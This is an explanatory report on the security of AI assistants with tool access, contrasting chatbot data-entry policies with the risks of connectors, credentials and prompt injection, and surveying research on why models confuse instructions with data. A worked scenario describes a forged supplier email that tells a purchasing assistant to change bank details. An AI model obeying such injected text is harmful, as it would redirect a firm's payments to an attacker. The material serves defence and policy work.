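# Security risks of AI assistants that can act on an organisation's systems, and what chatbot data-entry rules leave open

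## How an assistant that acts differs from a chatbot

Generative AI reached most workplaces as a chatbot, a program built on a language model that answers questions employees type. Employers responded with policies, and the central rule in most of them is a data-entry rule, which governs what information staff may type, paste or upload into an AI tool. Vendors have since connected the same kind of model to email, file storage and business databases. An assistant with tool access, or agent, can read a mailbox, look up a supplier, change the supplier's record and send a message about it, all in response to one request. The data-entry rule still covers the request, but not what the assistant then reads or changes, or whose access rights it uses.

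### The model and its context window

A language model takes text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, so it usually continues a question with an answer. Its context window is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. In a workplace chatbot, the window typically holds standing instructions from the vendor or the employer, the conversation so far and any document the employee has attached. It does not hold last week's conversation or the firm's contracts unless a person or software puts them there. Even within one conversation, the software around the model has to supply the earlier messages again each time the model runs.

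With a plain chatbot, an employee chooses the text that goes in, reads what comes out and decides what to do about it. A data-entry rule suits that arrangement well because the firm's information reaches the model only when the employee enters it.

A product called a "chatbot" may no longer fit this description, because many products that began as plain chatbots can now search the web, open files or send messages once an administrator switches those functions on. A better test is what the software around the model can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes a similar distinction. It describes generative AI as making content for people to use or act on, and agentic AI as joining a generative model to other software so that the system can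 take actions without waiting for a person.

### A purchasing assistant

An imaginary firm of 300 people sets up a purchasing assistant. The assistant can read the purchasing team's shared mailbox, a file store of contracts, quotations and price lists, and a database of suppliers. It can also send email from the shared address and edit the supplier records, which hold each supplier's contacts, payment terms and bank details. It cannot pay anyone. The accounts department does that in a separate system, using the bank details in the supplier record.

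This is a fairly modest set-up. In one scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an agent handles procurement approvals and vendor correspondence, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.

The firm did not have to write much software. It switched on three connectors, each of which gives the assistant access to one service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. A service that follows the standard provides a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, so assistants from different vendors can use the same connector. The firm's product also has stored memory, which saves short notes from one session, such as how a supplier prefers to be contacted, and loads them into the context window of later sessions.

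The harness is the software between the model and the connectors. It runs the model, carries out the model's requests and returns the results to it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security staff, notes that a harness may run on the customer's own machines, on a provider's, or across both. A firm of 300 people would probably rent the whole service. According to OpenAI, much of the responsibility for securing it then shifts to the provider, but the customer must still decide who may use the agent, which data and applications it may reach, and when a person must approve its actions. If a firm runs the harness in-house but an outside provider runs the model, the harness may still send that provider prompts, retrieved documents and tool results.

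### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee types, "Brandt Packaging wrote last week to say they have a new delivery contact. Please update their record and let them know." The harness assembles a context window from the firm's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, any stored notes and the employee's message, then runs the model on that text.

The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and specifies its inputs. A simplified example might be `search_mailbox(sender: "Brandt Packaging", period: "last 14 days")`. The tool call is only text, and the model has no direct connection to the mail server, so nothing has happened outside the conversation yet.

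The harness turns the text into an action. It picks out the call, checks that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form, and sends a request to the mail server with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system that the holder may use it. The mail server checks the credential and returns the matching messages, but it does not check whether the search was a sensible way to carry out the employee's request. The credential never needs to be in the model's context window. OpenAI describes set-ups that keep the use of sensitive credentials outside the context window by having a separate service store them and issue short-lived tokens.

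The harness adds the result, the full text of three emails from Brandt, to the context window and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's second output is a call that looks up Brandt's record in the supplier database. Its third overwrites the contact field, and its fourth sends Brandt a short confirmation. The harness carries out each call and adds the result to the context window, even if it is only a line reporting success. The fifth output contains no tool call, only a message to the employee that the record is up to date, so the loop ends.

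The employee typed two sentences and read one in reply. In between, the harness made four calls with the firm's credentials, and two of those calls changed something outside the conversation.

The firm decided which tools the assistant would have, but the model's outputs determined which of them ran, in what order and with what inputs. If the mailbox search had found nothing, the assistant might have searched the file store next. This flexibility is a large part of why agents are useful, because a programmer does not have to foresee every case. It also makes it hard to predict what an agent will do with its access.

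The loop can start without an employee. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance mentions triggers, which are conditions the designer sets for the system to act on. If the firm made each new email a trigger, a supplier's message arriving overnight would set off the same chain of calls, and this might go unnoticed until someone opened the supplier record the next day.

### Three differences that matter for security

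The assistant's context window contains text that no employee typed, pasted or uploaded. The purchasing team's address is on the firm's website and at the foot of every order, so anyone can write to it, and their messages may end up in the same window as the firm's own instructions. Quotations in the file store also come from outside the firm. OpenAI's guide warns that retrieved documents and tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions do. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts input to make a model follow the attacker's instructions.

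The firm's own information reaches the model by the same route. The employee in the example asked for a contact to be changed but did not choose which emails the search would return. If one of them contained Brandt's confidential prices or a driver's home telephone number, the model received that too. A data-entry rule might forbid staff to paste either into an AI tool, but the employee did not break it because they pasted nothing.

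The purchasing assistant's outputs also take effect before anyone reads them. When a chatbot gets a supplier's account number wrong, an employee has a chance to notice the error on screen, though people don't always check. When the purchasing assistant makes the same mistake in a tool call, the wrong number goes into the supplier record, and the accounts department may send Friday's payment to it. The firm can restore the record if someone spots the change in time, but some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that an outsider has already opened.

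OpenAI's guide has a useful measure for this, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. A plain chatbot can only produce text on a screen, but the purchasing assistant can change a bank account or email a contract to a stranger if its harness never pauses for approval. Many harnesses can pause before particular calls, so two firms with the same product and connectors may face quite different risks.

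The assistant's power to do any of this comes from its credentials, which determine what it can do without breaking into a system. Without them, a model can generate the words "change Brandt's bank details" without changing the database. Once the harness holds a token with editing rights, a tool call to the same effect alters the record. Switching on one more connector can give the assistant access to a new system, perhaps in an afternoon, while swapping in a better model does not. A more capable model can still do more with the same access, and may be better at finding weaknesses in the systems around it.

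Credentials tend to be broader than any single job. The purchasing assistant's token lets it edit every field of every supplier's record, but the employee's request needed only one field of one record. According to OpenAI's guide, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there. An employee with the same login would have some idea of where the job stops, and conventional software would follow fixed rules. An agent has neither safeguard unless someone builds limits around it. This problem rarely arises with a chatbot, because employees act on its answers under their own logins and within their own permissions.

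### How common such assistants are

Chatbots are still more widespread, but agents are no longer unusual in large organisations. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. They define an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, which fits the purchasing assistant. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among respondents from smaller organisations, which would normally include a 300-person firm. Respondents were describing their own employers, many were senior executives, and "scaling" can mean many things.

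Official statistics suggest lower use of AI. ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found that about 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used any kind of AI in June 2026, and 18% used large language models. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, 49% used any kind of AI. The ONS categories do not separate agents from chatbots.

Deploying an agent also doesn't mean letting it act freely. The clearest evidence is a regular survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, most recently the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the firms that responded, 80% had deployed agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report from November that relays the *Financial Times*. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades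 within the next year. The sample was small, as only about 100 regulated firms completed the whole questionnaire, and banks are probably more careful than most employers about what software may do unsupervised.

A purchasing assistant that changed bank details without human review might well belong with the 2%, while one that drafted the change for a buyer to approve probably would not. Both would read the same mailbox, so a low figure for autonomy is a poor guide to how many agents read text from outside the firm.

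## What organisational policies on generative AI usually require

Under the usual data-entry rule, employees may not enter confidential or personal information into public chatbots but may enter more of it into products their employer has approved. Most policies add a few other duties, mainly to check the tool's output. A firm that starts using a purchasing assistant today may well have such a policy, with a central rule that dates from when chatbots could do little except answer questions.

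### Where the data-entry rule came from

Employers began warning staff about chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Amazon was telling employees not to upload confidential information to them as early as January 2023, according to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023). The best-known leaks came that spring at Samsung Electronics. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that the company's chip-making Device Solution division found three cases of engineers uploading sensitive company information to ChatGPT. One employee reportedly uploaded confidential source code while asking for help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get quick minutes.

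On 1 May 2023 Samsung told staff at one of its biggest divisions to stop using generative AI tools. According to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023), the company was concerned that chatbot providers stored the data on their own servers, that it would be hard for Samsung to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it. Samsung soon described the ban as temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

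The worry about other users had some basis, because OpenAI reserved the right to train its models on what people entered into ChatGPT. But Gordon also notes that, a week before the ban, OpenAI had announced a way for users to opt out of training and said business subscribers would be opted out automatically. So the risk of pasting a document into ChatGPT already depended partly on the employee's type of account, and many later policies are based on that distinction.

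Bristows (2023), a London law firm, advised that employers should generally prohibit staff from uploading confidential information, and typically personal data too. It also recommended fact-checking the output, considering who owns it, and keeping a "white list" of approved tools. Policies from 2026 still include most of these measures.

### The usual clauses

Public bodies tend to publish their staff policies, so theirs are the easiest to read in full. A typical example, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) of Carmarthenshire County Council in Wales, prohibits staff from entering confidential or personal information into any public generative AI tool. Its examples include names and addresses, National Insurance numbers, social care records, unpublished reports and legal case notes.

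Brown's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* (2026), written for the City of Edinburgh Council, contains much the same ban, with examples from office work. Staff must not use unauthorised tools to draft letters containing a customer's details, upload spreadsheets of customer data for analysis, or record work meetings with an AI app on a personal phone.

Socitm, a UK association for people who run technology in local government, publishes a template that other councils can adapt. Its wording overlaps with both councils' policies, in places sentence for sentence, which weakens the evidence that the councils reached the same rules independently. However, similar bans appear well outside British local government. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced in October 2025, bars staff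 from entering personal information or anything classified OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above into public tools. It also advises staff to assume that anything they enter could become public.

Some policies require staff to alter information before using it. Under Socitm's template, even users with authorisation to enter private data should stick to anonymised or pseudonymised versions, unless they have explicit consent or another valid legal basis. (Pseudonymising means replacing names and other identifiers with codes.)

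Almost every policy limits which tools staff can use. The Socitm template treats any tool not on the organisation's list as unauthorised. In Edinburgh, a Data Ethics Board with an independent chair considers each proposal before and after the council's privacy and security assessments. The council keeps a public register of authorised tools, and the board reviews each system at least once a year.

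Policies require human review of the output just as often. Carmarthenshire requires staff to review all output before applying it. Edinburgh's staff must verify AI-generated content before using it, and council officers still make the final decisions. Staff guidance from Australia's Department of Finance also leaves final decisions to people.

The policies differ more on disclosure. Edinburgh wants a label on any content made with generative AI and supplies a sample footnote. Socitm considers a label unnecessary for routine internal work such as drafting emails. The Department of Finance requires disclosure in some cases, such as when AI-generated content significantly influences a decision or no subject-matter expert has reviewed it.

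Policies also commonly require training. The department's staff must complete a course on AI in government before using any AI tool, and Edinburgh provides online training for everyone its policy covers. Socitm's template requires training, with periodic refreshers on subjects such as prompt writing, bias checks and handling sensitive data.

### Rules that depend on where the data is processed

Many policies let staff enter far more information into some products than others. One example is the Welsh Government's *ChatGPT and Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), a notice from the official responsible for its information risks. Staff may use Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot for Bing with OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information, a UK government marking for material that needs extra care. The notice allows this because queries to these products stay within the government's network boundary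 and are not used to train any language model.

With other tools, such as ChatGPT, staff may enter only information that is already public. The notice also warns them that a question can reveal information even if they don't paste in any documents. For example, a chief executive who asks a chatbot about redundancy law reveals that the organisation may be considering redundancies.

Suppose an official wants a summary of a sensitive briefing. The notice permits this in Copilot and forbids it in ChatGPT, even though either product might get the summary wrong. The relevant difference is where the text goes and what the provider may do with it.

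The Australian Department of Finance makes a similar distinction. According to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, a trade-press report on the department's 2026 guidance, the classification of the data determines which tool staff may use, whatever the task. Staff may enter only unofficial and non-sensitive official information into public chatbots. Those with a full Copilot licence may use its "work mode", which runs inside the department's own environment, for sensitive and protected material if they have registered the use. The department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* gives the same reason as the Welsh notice, that Copilot operates within the department's protected network.

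Rules like these sensibly address who receives the data, but they reveal little about what the product can do with it. The product they allow for the most sensitive information is also the one most closely connected to the organisation's own files and mail. Collab365's *Microsoft issues security rules for AI agents that can now send emails* reports that by June 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot could send email and change calendar entries. An employer's licence and settings affect which features its staff can use. But if the Welsh Government switched these features on, both of its reasons for approving Copilot in 2024 could still be true, and neither would be relevant to whether Copilot should send email.

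### Clauses on assistants that act

Carmarthenshire's policy has no clause on assistants that can take actions. It covers the council's own subscription tools, including Copilot, with a milder form of the data-entry rule, under which staff should take care when "inputting information" into them.

Edinburgh's policy defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, decide and take actions with minimal human intervention. It also covers integrations, the plug-ins and programming interfaces that connect generative AI to services such as email. The council must test these for how they handle hateful or threatening input, whether their answers are factual, and how they store data. None of these tests would show which records a connected assistant can change. The ban on delegating final decisions to AI might help, but it is unclear whether updating a supplier's delivery contact, or even its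 bank details, would count as one.

Socitm's template goes further. Its scope note warns that agentic AI may require additional controls, and a short clause says that people may not be able to review every output of an agent-based system in real time. For those systems, the template allows later review, sampling or audit, with testing before deployment and closer monitoring where the risk is higher. It also requires approval before anyone connects generative AI to internal systems, and it limits each person or program to the access its task needs (least privilege). A council that adopted all of this would have the beginnings of a policy on agents. But later review has a weakness for something like the purchasing assistant, because a reviewer has to find a changed bank account before the next payment run.

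An organisation may also keep its rules for agents in another document. In June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agentic AI to the Australian government's technical standard for AI, which someone who read only the staff guidance on public chatbots would miss. Other security policies may also cover some of what a generative AI policy leaves out, so an organisation whose generative AI policy doesn't mention agents may still have controls on them.

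The clearest exception among these policies is the *Generative AI Usage Policy* of UIS DevOps, a software development team within the University of Cambridge's IT service whose members use coding agents. The policy, last reviewed in October 2026, has the usual clauses on approved tools, disclosure and human review. It also requires staff to treat any credential an agent can reach as disclosed, and to keep agents away from every credential that could read production data or change a live system.

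Hiding a password's value from the agent does not satisfy this rule because, according to the policy, an agent that never sees a key can still do everything the key allows. The policy also addresses the reasoning behind the Welsh and Australian rules. An enterprise contract governs how the vendor treats the university's data but does not affect how an agent uses a credential.

University of Cambridge UIS DevOps also restricts connectors. Staff may use only trusted MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, and must check what each server can access before enabling it. An agent that controls a web browser needs a separate browser profile, signed in only to the services the task requires. These rules suit developers, who run agents on their own machines and understand credentials. A purchasing team would need quite different rules, but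 the policy shows that an ordinary staff document can cover what an agent can access.

### How common these rules are

Some of the few figures on what workplace policies contain come from *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026), a University of Regensburg survey of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. The paper came out in August 2026, but respondents answered in about early 2024, when OpenAI's enterprise plan had been on sale for only five months. More than half, 121, said their employer had no policy or that they knew of none. The other 103 chose from a list of restrictions and could pick more than one.

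| Restriction | Respondents (of 103) |
|---|---|
| Anonymise or de-identify anything entered | 47 |
| Enter no personal information | 43 |
| Use only documents up to a set level of confidentiality | 41 |
| Limits on sharing ChatGPT's output | 36 |
| Use limited to certain departments or people | 33 |
| Other restrictions | 13 |
| Training required before use | 12 |

The survey's three most common answers are all data-entry rules. But the list had no option about tool access, meaning which systems ChatGPT could connect to or what it could do in them, so a respondent whose employer had such a rule could only have ticked "other". The survey therefore can't show that employers lacked rules on tool access, and few people would have needed such a rule for ChatGPT in early 2024. The answers also rely on employees' memory, and a third of the sample worked in IT.

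A larger collection of policy texts, *IGGA* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025), is of limited use here. It contains 160 guidelines and policy statements from companies in 14 sectors, taken from company websites and news reports. The researchers replaced companies that had no such document, so the collection can't show how many companies have a policy. The texts date from 2024 or earlier and average about 650 words, which suggests that many are public statements rather than full staff rules. The analysis counts words and measures how similar the sectors' vocabularies are, but it does not report how many companies banned entering personal data or had a rule on connected tools.

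More recently, ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of them. Of these, 38% said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. Another 30% reported a limited policy and 25% reported none. Respondents judged for themselves whether a policy was "comprehensive", and the published results do not show what the policies contained.

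ISACA's respondents are also the people most likely to work somewhere with a policy, or to have written it. Mills & Reeve's *Does my organisation need an AI policy?* (2025) cites a KPMG and University of Melbourne survey of more than 48,000 adults in 47 countries, in which 41% reported that their organisation had no AI policy. Some may not have known that a policy existed.

### Four assumptions behind the rule

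The data-entry rule and the clauses that usually come with it would cover most of the security risk if four things were true:

1. Information reaches the model only when a person enters it.
2. The harm to prevent is disclosure to the provider.
3. A person reads the output before anything happens.
4. Approving a product once settles what it can do.

The wording of the policies usually depends on these premises, though the policies do not present them as such. The bans apply to what staff "enter", "input" or "upload". An employee can obey such a ban only by deciding what to put in, so it has no effect on text that reaches the model another way. The Department of Finance's guidance is a partial exception, because it tells staff to understand what personal information is in the records an AI tool accesses.

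The concern with disclosure goes back to Samsung's fear of losing control of data on someone else's servers. This concern also explains why the Welsh Government could relax its rule for Copilot once it was satisfied about where queries went. If its main worry had been what Copilot might do to its own systems, knowing where queries were processed would have done little to address it.

Clauses that require staff to review AI output work when the output is a draft, such as a letter that staff can check before sending. They are harder to apply to a tool call, unless someone has set the software that runs the assistant to wait for approval.

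The policies rely least on the assumption that one approval is enough. Edinburgh reviews its AI systems every year, and Socitm's template calls for another review when a model, its data or its configuration changes. But an approved-tools list normally names products, and a product can gain a connector or the ability to send email without changing its name. An annual review might not cover the new capability until eleven months after it was added.

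All four assumptions were reasonable for ChatGPT as most offices used it in early 2023, when it was still a plain chatbot.

### What the rule protects well

Disclosing data to a provider is still harmful. Le, a director at Australia's privacy regulator, warns that once staff have put personal information into a generative AI system, it is difficult to track or control and may be impossible to remove. A rule that stops staff from entering the information avoids this problem. Le also distinguishes between products, noting that a system on an organisation's own premises or in a private cloud may carry fewer privacy risks because it does not disclose personal information to another entity.

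The rule also works for employees with little technical knowledge. Someone who misunderstands how ChatGPT handles data can still follow an instruction not to paste customer records into a public chatbot. Such misunderstandings were common among respondents to a survey by Nirschl and colleagues, who scored an average of 36% when judging eleven statements about ChatGPT's data handling. Nine in ten wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise their personal information. People at organisations with a policy scored only slightly higher than the rest, at 39% compared with 34%.

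Software can enforce part of the rule. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends upload blockers and data loss prevention tools, which look for sensitive information leaving an organisation. The same guidance warns that restrictive policies lead to significant use of AI outside the organisation's oversight, so a stricter rule does not always reduce disclosure.

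People also break the rule. Le describes a fictional insurer, modelled on a breach that a real organisation reported to the regulator. The insurer banned uploads of personal information and had software to detect them. An employee still uploaded a customer's financial hardship application to ChatGPT for a summary, including details of the customer's health and family. The summary played down important parts of the application, and the insurer relied on it when refusing the customer's request. The data-entry rule was a good one, and following it might have prevented this. But having people in the process did not guarantee that the summary was properly checked.

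### Three cases

Suppose a salesperson at the 300-person firm pastes a list of 400 clients, with their names, telephone numbers and discounts, into a free public chatbot and asks it to sort them by region. The rule was made for this case, which closely matches Edinburgh's example of the customer spreadsheet. The salesperson chooses to enter the information, the main danger is what the provider might do with it, and the salesperson will see the sorted list before using it. Following the rule keeps the list inside the firm, and an upload blocker may still stop the list from leaving if the salesperson breaks the rule.

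Now suppose the same list is in the firm's file store, and the salesperson asks a licensed assistant which clients in the north have not ordered since the spring. The assistant finds the list through a connector, and the harness puts all 400 entries into the context window. The salesperson typed only a harmless question, and nobody had a chance to anonymise the list because nobody handled it. The firm's contract may well cover disclosure to the provider, and a rule like the Welsh Government's would have allowed the salesperson to paste the list into this product anyway.

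A data-entry rule does not address, for example, whether this salesperson should be able to see every client's discount, or where the assistant might send the information next. Existing controls on the files may not settle these questions either. Microsoft (2026) gave several AI tools a link to a file in SharePoint, its document storage service, and asked each for a summary. In some tests, the tool had access to the file and Microsoft saw no sign that its data loss prevention policy was blocking anything. Microsoft had an interest in the result because it was comparing its own Copilot with other companies' products, and both products and settings change. Still, a firm can't assume that a control that works on browser uploads will also work on a connector.

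In the last case, an email apparently from Brandt Packaging arrives in the purchasing team's mailbox. It includes an instruction for the assistant to replace the bank details in Brandt's record, which is a prompt injection. The assistant may or may not follow it. If it does, the harness changes the record using the firm's own credentials, and Friday's payment goes to the attacker.

The attacker wrote the text and no employee entered anything, so rules on what staff may enter do not apply. Classifying the information would not help, because the email need not contain anything confidential. The provider's contract covers everything the provider received, and the damage is in the firm's own supplier database. A human review clause would help only if the harness waited for approval before changing the record. The firm may also have approved the product when it only summarised mail.

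The University of Cambridge UIS DevOps policy comes closest to this case of the rules above. It warns that text an agent reads can manipulate the agent, and that an agent that also holds credentials can be made to leak them. The purchasing team's data-entry rule has no such warning, and an employee who followed it perfectly might never have opened the email.

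## What prompt injection is and why models are open to it

The email asking the purchasing assistant to change Brandt Packaging's bank details works only if the assistant's model treats a stranger's text as an instruction. It does not exploit a flaw in the mail server or the supplier database. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and it is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same context window.

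### Direct and indirect injection

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. His definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, limits the term to attacks on applications that join untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the developer.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, uses a wider definition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's August 2026 list defines prompt injection as any input, from an attacker or a legitimate user, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That could include an honest email that accidentally confuses an assistant. Practitioners put prompt injection first on the list for the third year running, although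 a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says firms fight the attack hard, so fewer clear cases reach public databases, which is plausible but difficult to check.

In direct injection, the attacker types into the application. For example, a visitor to a shop's website might try to make its customer-service chatbot reveal the shop's private instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant and leaves text where the assistant will read it.

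Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They showed that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when people viewing the page could not see it. They also foresaw email assistants that would read a hostile message and forward it to other people.

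One route for prompt injection is through an employee. An attacker hides a prompt in text on a website, and the employee copies the text and pastes it into ChatGPT. The usual data-entry rule would allow this because text from a public website is not confidential.

### Jailbreaking, poisoning and phishing

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break the safety rules its developer trained into it, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional story. Willison (2024) complained that people often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The person jailbreaking a model is usually its user, whereas indirect injection makes the model act against its user's interests. An injected instruction also need not break any safety rule. Changing a supplier's bank details is ordinary office work, so a model that refused every forbidden request might still follow an injected instruction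 to do it.

Training-data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, when someone tampers with the text a developer uses to train a model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks partly by when they take effect, separating payloads in training data or model weights from those that act within a single run. If the firm deletes the hostile Brandt email, the assistant's next session is unaffected unless the assistant saved a note from the email. The flaw in a poisoned model, however, is present at every firm that uses the model.

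Unlike phishing, which has to deceive a person, an email containing a prompt injection can succeed without anyone opening it, so training staff to spot suspicious messages gives little protection. An attacker could also combine the two by hijacking an assistant to recommend a scam website to its user, who may trust the assistant more than a strange email.

### One stream of tokens

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the simplest case as F(p‖d), where a model F runs on a prompt p followed by data d. In its example, p is an instruction to fix the problems in a bug report, and d is the report. Whoever writes the report can include their own instruction in it, which the model receives as more text after the developer's prompt.

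In real products, the harness does mark the parts with role tags, which show where the system's instructions, the user's message and each tool result begin. Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. As *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes it, system instructions take precedence over the user's, and the user's over any in third-party content. So the purchasing assistant's model receives Brandt's email labelled as a tool result, and its training should make it give any instructions in the email low priority.

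Neither the label nor the training stops a low-ranking instruction from affecting the output. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

Some of the best evidence on why labels fail comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role tag surrounds a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could not rely on the wording. Then they put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags.

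Across four models, the probes gave the messages a 76–88% probability of being the user's and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's, even though the tags marked them as tool output. The models represented text that sounded like a user's as the user's, whatever its label. In a separate test of attempts to steal a file, the attacks succeeded far more often when the probes gave the injected command a high "user" score. Ye and colleagues probed only medium-sized models, and larger commercial ones may keep better track of the tags.

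### The comparison with databases

In December 2025 a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), named only as David C, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against taking the comparison with SQL injection too far.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by inserting whatever a visitor types in the "name" box, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL there may get the database to run it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command first and supplies the visitor's text separately as a value. If a supplier then registered a line of SQL as its company name, the database would store it as text and not run it.

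*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this fix did not depend on better detection of malicious input. The database no longer has to assess whether input is malicious at all. Natural language has no equivalent fix, because "please update our bank details" has the same grammar in an employee's request as in a stranger's email.

David C argues that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, since there is "only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to favour the real instructions and marking the data are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore advises firms to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

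### The confused deputy

That phrase refers to a mishap in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) that Tymshare's customers could run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file.

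The billing records were in the same directory. A customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had permission to change that file even though the customer did not. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to show which it was using for a particular write. The solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no ordinary customer would have one for the billing records.

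The purchasing assistant is in a similar position, because it has the firm's permission to edit supplier records and reads text from people who have no such permission. But Tymshare's programmers knew which write served the customer and which served the company, and only needed a way to express it. A model's tool call is computed from everything in the context window, so a programmer has no line of code in which to separate the employee's wishes from the supplier's. This is why David C adds "inherently". Limiting the assistant's authority still helps, since an attacker cannot misuse a permission the assistant lacks.

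### Does the missing boundary rule out a fix?

David C's post says in one place that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" and in another that the risk "can't be mitigated". The fact that models predict the next token does not establish the second, stronger claim. A model that predicts tokens can still learn to treat two kinds of text differently, for instance by summarising a command in an email instead of carrying it out. Many models do this most of the time, but the usual design does not guarantee it.

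Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a design. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model can't always tell where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far the model's internal representations of the two differ. It is 1 when they do not overlap at all and 0 when they are identical. Trusted and untrusted text share many words, so there is some overlap.
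2. Untrusted text has to influence the model's calculations. Otherwise the assistant could not summarise an email.
3. Developers can train a model on only a limited number of wordings, while an attacker can choose from an endless supply.

For the deeper layers of a model, the overlap in the first step is an assumption, supported by measurements from one fairly small model.

The argument shows more convincingly that training gives no guarantee than that every model must fail. A model that behaves well on the wordings a developer has tried may or may not behave well on others. The security property in the proof also differs somewhat from resistance to injection. It requires a model's decisions about tools to stay the same when someone re-encodes a text without changing its meaning, so a model that obeyed every command in every email, however the sender phrased it, could satisfy it.

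Pant and colleagues also limit the result to defences inside the shared pipeline. It does not cover a model that processes trusted and untrusted text separately, or software outside the pipeline that decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

Normally, a word starts with the same numerical representation in the model whether it comes from the employee or a supplier. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the representation of every word the software has classed as data, which gives the model a signal that an attacker can't forge by typing a marker. Average attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. The models were small and the second result is still poor, but the findings suggest that the lack of separation between instructions and data is partly a design choice. Even a clearer label doesn't guarantee that the model will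 ignore instructions in the labelled text.

Training and filtering have not worked well against prompt injection so far. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) describes a study in which researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

Because the model lacks this boundary, a firm can't rely on the model alone, but it can still protect Brandt's bank details. If the assistant's token has no permission to edit them, the database will reject the change whatever the model outputs. David C likewise recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

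### A hostile email in the purchasing assistant

Suppose an attacker knows that Brandt supplies the firm and emails the purchasing team's public address under Brandt's name. The message has no attachment or link, so a spam filter has little to detect, and the mail server stores it with the team's other mail.

The next day an employee makes the same request to update Brandt's delivery contact. This time the mailbox search returns four messages instead of three, and the harness copies them all into the context window, labelled as search results. Nothing has gone wrong yet, since the assistant has to read Brandt's messages to do the job.

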